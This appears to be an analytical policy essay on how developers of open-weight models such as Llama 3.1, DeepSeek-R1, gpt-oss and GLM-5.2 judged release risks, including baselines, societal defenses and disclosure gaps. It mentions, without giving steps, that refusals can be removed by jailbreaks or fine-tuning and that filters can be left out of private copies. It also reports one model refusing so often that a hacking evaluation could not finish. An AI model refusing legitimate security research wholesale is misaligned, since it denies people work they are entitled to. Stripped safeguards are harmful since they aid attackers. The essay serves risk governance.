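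CAISI, the US government's testing center, got similar results. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on June 16, 2026. CAISI found that it matched GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model released six months earlier, in overall ability, and Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports even more favorable results from two security companies, which found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, at roughly half the running cost.

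GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability on a set of tasks from SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, but the gap in safeguards was much wider. The tasks covered offensive hacking and biology that could serve either research or weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

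Refusing every such task would not be ideal either, because security researchers and biologists have legitimate reasons to ask. A skilled attacker could also have removed GLM-5.2's refusals if it had any. Their absence matters more for people without that skill. With earlier models, they had to find a jailbreak or an altered copy. If a developer compares its next model with GLM-5.2, which is both highly capable and willing to help, the new model may seem to add little risk even if its safeguards are poor.

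Z.ai was more careful with its next model. On August 14, it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Security partners took part in the evaluation, and Z.ai then published the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT license, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organizations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by publicly warning about open models whose hacking skills are close to the best.

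By the fall, Meta had released Muse Spark Open, so leading open models no longer came only from China. Reflection AI's results showed that open models already scored well above the median expert on written biology questions.

OpenAI's assessments show how much the field had changed since gpt-oss. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. A year later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a closed model it had not yet released. This is a weaker claim than finding that Astra had reached that level. But if open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, people will be able to download a model with similar hacking skills within months of Astra's release.

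### Whether anyone reassessed the defenses

A rising baseline would matter less if defenses improved as well. In the invented example, if better defenses raise the danger line by 1 point with every release, the open models reach it at the tenth release instead of the seventh. To stay safe indefinitely, defenders would have to raise the line by at least 3 points with each release, and somebody would have to check that they had.

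OpenAI did not check this for gpt-oss. It updated the baseline when new rival models appeared, but it had no estimate of defenses to update. Z.ai's two-week delay came closer because it involved people who work on security, but two weeks is short for the many organizations that are slow to install patches.

Open models can strengthen the defense too. GLM-5.2 was one of the models Hugging Face used to defend itself during the 2026 security incident that Zuckerberg mentioned. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told reporters that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack, which most hospitals lack.

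Bengio and colleagues describe efforts to build societal resilience against AI risks as uneven and largely untested. They found that industry-linked programs had committed tens of millions of dollars to this work, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 alone. They also found little concrete evidence about how well most of the measures work against AI-assisted attacks. Without such evidence, nobody can say whether the capability level at which a release becomes dangerous has risen, fallen or stayed the same since Llama 3.1.

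According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), governments also lack a clear mechanism for deciding when to restrict open releases, even though American and British agencies have recognized such restrictions as one of the strongest safeguards available. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly covers only certain closed models, although NTIA had wanted the government to monitor closed models for early warning about open ones. That warning time has since become shorter, at least for hacking.

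In their guide, Tse and colleagues propose rules that would trigger a new evaluation when circumstances change, because a comparison made on release day doesn't establish how much harm may follow. Their framework also counts resilience, so an assessor who followed it would have to examine defenses each time. Z.ai helped write the guide, which came out in November 2026, five months after GLM-5.2.

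## Whether the assumptions were stated and justified

Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI published far more about their models than about existing societal defenses. Kapoor and colleagues designed six steps for grading studies that warn about open models. A developer arguing that a release is safe has to address the same points, so the steps also help locate the gaps in what these companies published.

### The six steps applied to the three releases

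In the table below, "supported" means the developer gave or cited evidence for a step. "Stated" means it addressed the step, perhaps in a single sentence, without evidence. The Llama 3.1 column covers Meta's research papers and Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, and the R1 column covers the September 2025 paper and its safety report.

| Step | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | supported | stated | supported |
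| Existing risk | supported | absent | stated |
| Existing defenses | stated | absent | stated |
| Evidence of marginal risk | supported | stated | supported |
| Ease of defense | supported | supported | stated |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | stated | stated | supported |

On the day DeepSeek released R1, every entry in its column would have been "absent".

Meta and OpenAI both gave some detail about the attackers they considered. Meta tested novices and experts separately, and Wan and colleagues chose cyber threats that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the White House had already raised. OpenAI assumed a skilled team with at least a million dollars for computing. DeepSeek named jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning as dangers but didn't say who might use them or with what resources.

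Only Meta measured what people could do without its model, by giving a comparison group access to the web alone. Wallace and colleagues cited reports that criminals already used language models for phishing, but had no comparison group.

DeepSeek's rating for marginal risk is "stated" because it acknowledged that R1's stronger reasoning could make dangerous plans more practical. This implies that R1 adds some risk, but DeepSeek didn't estimate how much.

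DeepSeek gave better evidence than OpenAI on ease of defense, because it measured how much its own filter reduced unsafe answers. OpenAI told deployers that they might need extra safeguards and called for investment in society's resilience, but gave no data on either.

Wan and colleagues addressed uncertainty by listing a limitation for each of the eight risks they assessed. OpenAI went further by reporting confidence intervals and checking whether more attempts at each question would change its results. DeepSeek at least stated that its better scores depended on a control system that privately run copies lack.

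No developer supported its account of existing defenses with evidence. OpenAI's rating of "stated" is generous, since it is based on the remark that needing hundreds of attempts would deter an attacker who wants to stay undetected.

### Five defenses, one at a time

The next table shows whether each developer named a defense, whether its safety case relied on that defense, and whether the developer gave evidence that the defense works ("tested").

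| Defense | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer filters | named, relied on, tested | named, relied on, tested | named, relied on for ordinary harms, untested |
| Software patching and monitoring | named, not relied on, untested | not named | implied, relied on in one argument, untested |
| Control of biological and chemical materials | named, not relied on, untested | not named | named in a test, not relied on, no separate result |
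| Public health | not named | not named | not named |
| Action by large institutions | named, relied on, untested | not named | not named |

Filters are the only defense that any of the three developers tested, and an attacker with a private copy of the model can leave them out. For this reason, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) excludes filters from its list of safeguards specific to open weights.

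OpenAI also pointed out that deployers can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist jailbreaks they encounter. This is an advantage of open weights for deployers with the skills to do it, but OpenAI didn't test how well it works.

Wan and colleagues mentioned that if Llama made people better at hacking, defenders could use it to find and fix flaws in their own networks sooner. Their conclusion that the risk was low didn't depend on this.

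Teams in Meta's weapons study had to plan around controls on materials. If plans made with Llama failed at the buying stage, those controls may explain part of Meta's reassuring result. Meta combined the scores for all stages, so readers can't tell whether plans failed there.

OpenAI's written biology questions covered five stages of making a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Without refusals, gpt-oss and competing models all seemed able to handle information about every stage. If people can learn from models how to get dangerous materials, it matters more whether suppliers will provide those materials. SecureBio's screening tasks may have touched on this, but OpenAI reported no separate result for them.

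None of the developers discussed public health, although OpenAI's call for investment in resilience covered biological threats.

OpenAI also treated the safeguards on o3, one of its closed models, as if they stopped nobody. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get by jailbreaking a closed model or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. If o3's safeguards do stop some attackers, gpt-oss could give those people help they couldn't get from o3, and comparing the models' scores wouldn't show this. The comparison with R1 and Kimi K2 avoids this problem, since anyone can download those models and remove their refusals.

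### When a developer can leave defenses out

A developer doesn't always need to measure defenses. In the earlier invented example, people make 100 attempts at an attack and 10% are workable. The table compares two defenses that each let one of the workable attacks through before the release. One, like an email filter, stops 90% of workable attacks however many there are. The other, a team of investigators, can stop at most nine.

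| Effect of the release | Workable attacks | Successes if defenses stop 90% | Successes if defenses stop at most nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain for attackers | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Workable share rises from 10% to 11% | 11 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Attempts rise from 100 to 300 | 30 | 3 | 21 |

If a release gives attackers nothing new and attracts no new attackers, the same attacks face the same defenses as before, and the same number succeed however strong those defenses are. A developer who has established both conditions can reasonably say nothing about the defenses.

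If the gain is small, however, the developer needs to know which kind of defense it is dealing with. One more workable attack hardly affects the filter, but it doubles the number of successes against the investigators, who were already working at their limit.

The developer could still avoid measuring defenses by assuming they stop nothing. In this example, the release would then add at most one success per 100 attempts. That might be acceptable for minor fraud but not for an attack that could start a pandemic. The developer would also need to estimate how many people will try, which none of the three did.

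The last row is the easiest to overlook because a capability test or an uplift study would show no effect. The model makes no individual attacker more capable, but it is so cheap or convenient that three times as many people attempt an attack. Successes triple against the filter and rise from 1 to 21 against the investigators.

A model could also help attackers avoid detection, so that defenses would stop a smaller share of them. Meta's weapons study did include avoiding detection in its scoring, but only for plans on paper.

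### What each release claimed

Meta mostly claimed, based on its studies of Llama 3.1, that the model gave attackers no gain. If that was exactly right and Llama attracted no new attackers, Meta had no need to examine defenses such as patching or public health. But the studies could have missed a modest gain, in which case the state of those defenses would matter.

The harm from phishing also depends on how many attempts attackers make. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama might help attackers "scale" moderately convincing campaigns, which would mean more attempts even if each message were no more persuasive. The best reply to this concern is again that Qwen 2 was already available.

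Zuckerberg's letter instead claimed that larger institutions would keep attackers in check. That argument requires evidence about defenses, and a comparison with social networks provides very little.

OpenAI claimed a gain for gpt-oss in biology, so its failure to discuss defenses is a gap, though a fairly modest one because the measured gain was small. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results showed "a minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models", but they had compared only capabilities.

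They also didn't examine whether gpt-oss would increase the number of attackers, although it is unusually easy to run. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading the larger model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. That count includes repeat downloads, and nearly all the people downloading it are presumably honest. But test scores can't measure how widely a model spreads, which affects how many people could try to misuse it.

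In cybersecurity, OpenAI argued only that gpt-oss was too weak to do catastrophic damage. Defenses matter less to that argument as long as the model is that weak, but they would still affect how many smaller attacks succeed.

DeepSeek claimed neither that R1 added nothing nor that it added only a little, which makes its silence about defenses the hardest to defend.

No agreed standard required the three developers to assess societal defenses. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Their framework includes resilience as a factor, with examples such as DNA screening, better cybersecurity and public education about misinformation, but they recommend a "holistic judgment" and give no scale for measuring resilience. A developer following the framework would still have to work out how much resilience is enough.

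### What other developers disclose

Casper and colleagues examined what developers publish about technical safeguards. They selected the ten organizations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, as of October 2025, that had released language or multimodal models that year. For each one's most popular new model family, they looked for mentions of five practices:

- filtering training data for safety;
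- training the model to resist tampering;
- testing tampered versions of the model;
- releasing the model in stages;
- tracing copies and altered versions after release.

Six of the ten developers mentioned safety filtering, most briefly in a few sentences and, in IBM's case, in a dedicated section. Only OpenAI reported testing a tampered model. No developer mentioned the other three practices, so 43 of the 50 entries in the table are "No Mention". The results were similar for six image and video generators, only two of which had documents that mentioned safety filtering.

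Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may follow a practice without mentioning it, and that they didn't judge quality. They also didn't look for baselines or societal defenses, but the lack of tampering tests is relevant to both. A developer who hasn't tested a model after tampering can't say how much the altered model would add to attackers' abilities, so they can't show that it is safe to ignore defenses.

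Filters are more common. Casper and colleagues note that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released filter models alongside their main models, as Meta did with Llama Guard.

Tse and colleagues write that most current evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and rival models. Their framework dates from November 2026, but they take this finding from the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, published nine days after R1 and months before gpt-oss, so it describes practice at the beginning of 2025.

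Zhang surveyed how developers describe the attackers they have in mind. Of the twelve developers that had published policies on severe AI risks by April 2026, four (Cohere, NAVER, NVIDIA and xAI) did not describe an attacker for either mass-casualty weapons or hacking. By contrast, the start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. An evaluator can use a description that specific to set a test's length and budget. It would also help in judging defenses, because a control that stops an undergraduate may not stop a state.

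Published ratings of developers don't appear to fill the gap. The 2025 grading of companies' definitions of acceptable risk dealt with a related but separate question.

### Whether the three cases are typical

In the table by Casper and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 resemble DeepSeek's R1 more than gpt-oss. Google and Alibaba each wrote one to three sentences about safety filtering and mentioned none of the other four practices, while DeepSeek mentioned none of the five. The table isn't enough to judge whether Google or Alibaba compared their models with a baseline or thought about societal defenses.

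There is less evidence about Kimi K2, which was not among the ten models. Its developer, Moonshot, is not on Zhang's list of companies with published safety policies, and neither are Alibaba and DeepSeek. Google is on the list, but a company policy doesn't explain why a particular model was safe to release. Zhang observes that developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not made this kind of disclosure, even though they have the least control over their models after release.

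The evidence suggests that gpt-oss was better documented than most open releases, and that Llama 3.1 probably was too, given its uplift studies. DeepSeek's silence on release day was more typical. Its later safety report was unusual because few developers have published so many unfavorable results about their own models.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. The comparison only requires those two models to be capable and available, so their limited documentation doesn't weaken it.

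One company, Z.AI, has changed its approach. It mentioned none of the five practices for GLM-4.5 in 2025, but a year later it released GLM-5.3 in stages.

### Critics of the tests and critics of the defenses

Most outside criticism of the three releases focused on the models and the tests, such as Cisco's jailbreaks of R1 and METR's review of gpt-oss. Zhang quotes a broader criticism by David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If he is right, a release needs justification beyond test results, and strong societal defenses are an obvious candidate.

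Zhang is one of the few critics who have examined the defenses themselves, and questions the common argument that open models strengthen collective defense. AI tools are still unreliable, so defenders hesitate to use them in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. Zhang cites an early poll of experts suggesting that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

Kapoor and colleagues had expected the opposite in 2024, because defenders have better access to their own systems. The disagreement is partly about how much errors matter. An attacker whose AI tool fails nine times out of ten can keep trying, but a hospital can't install a tool that breaks its network one time in ten. Errors do defenders much less harm when the tool is used to find flaws, because a person can check each result before acting on it. Neither an expert poll nor the general argument about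 access settles whether attackers or defenders benefit more in practice.

A release assessment would need facts like Greenblatt's about gaps in DNA screening and Papadatos's about slow-moving hospitals. But none of Greenblatt, Papadatos and Zhang set out to check one developer's assumptions against each of the defenses it depended on.

### Whether governments should do this instead

Developers could reply that assessing society's defenses is a job for governments. A company can't inspect hospitals' patching records or find out which DNA suppliers skip their checks, and some of the relevant information is secret. A company also has a commercial interest in concluding that the defenses are good enough. Having every developer estimate the same defenses separately would also be wasteful.

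Governments also control some of the most useful measures. A ban on selling a dangerous material without a license works against users of every model, including those already released.

This is a good argument against asking developers to measure defenses, but they should still say which defenses they rely on. The developer decides whether and when to publish, and a government that later finds a weakness can't withdraw the model. According to Zhang, governments have so far mostly required companies to be transparent about severe misuse risks, without prescribing particular technical measures. Nobody examines the defenses if developers leave that to governments and governments ask only for what developers choose to examine.

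A developer could state what its case assumes and how far those assumptions could fail before its conclusion changed, and others could check them. For instance, OpenAI could have written that its view of hacking risk assumes most targets would notice hundreds of failed attempts. A national cybersecurity agency could then have said whether this is true of banks, clinics and water companies. Kapoor and colleagues similarly advise developers to disclose which safety practices they leave to deployers. This proposal would extend that disclosure to what developers leave to the rest of society.

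The effort developers put into justifying their assumptions could also depend on the model's capability. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard evaluations for those that match them, and lighter checks for weaker models. If the same scale applied to assumptions about defenses, R1, which roughly matched o1, would have needed a fuller account than a small model like gpt-oss-20b.

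Publishing such assumptions could reveal weak defenses and help attackers choose targets. Developers could share the sensitive details privately with the agencies and companies responsible for those defenses, and publish only the general assumption. Z.AI's early access for security partners shows that a developer can consult defenders before publishing weights if it accepts a short delay.
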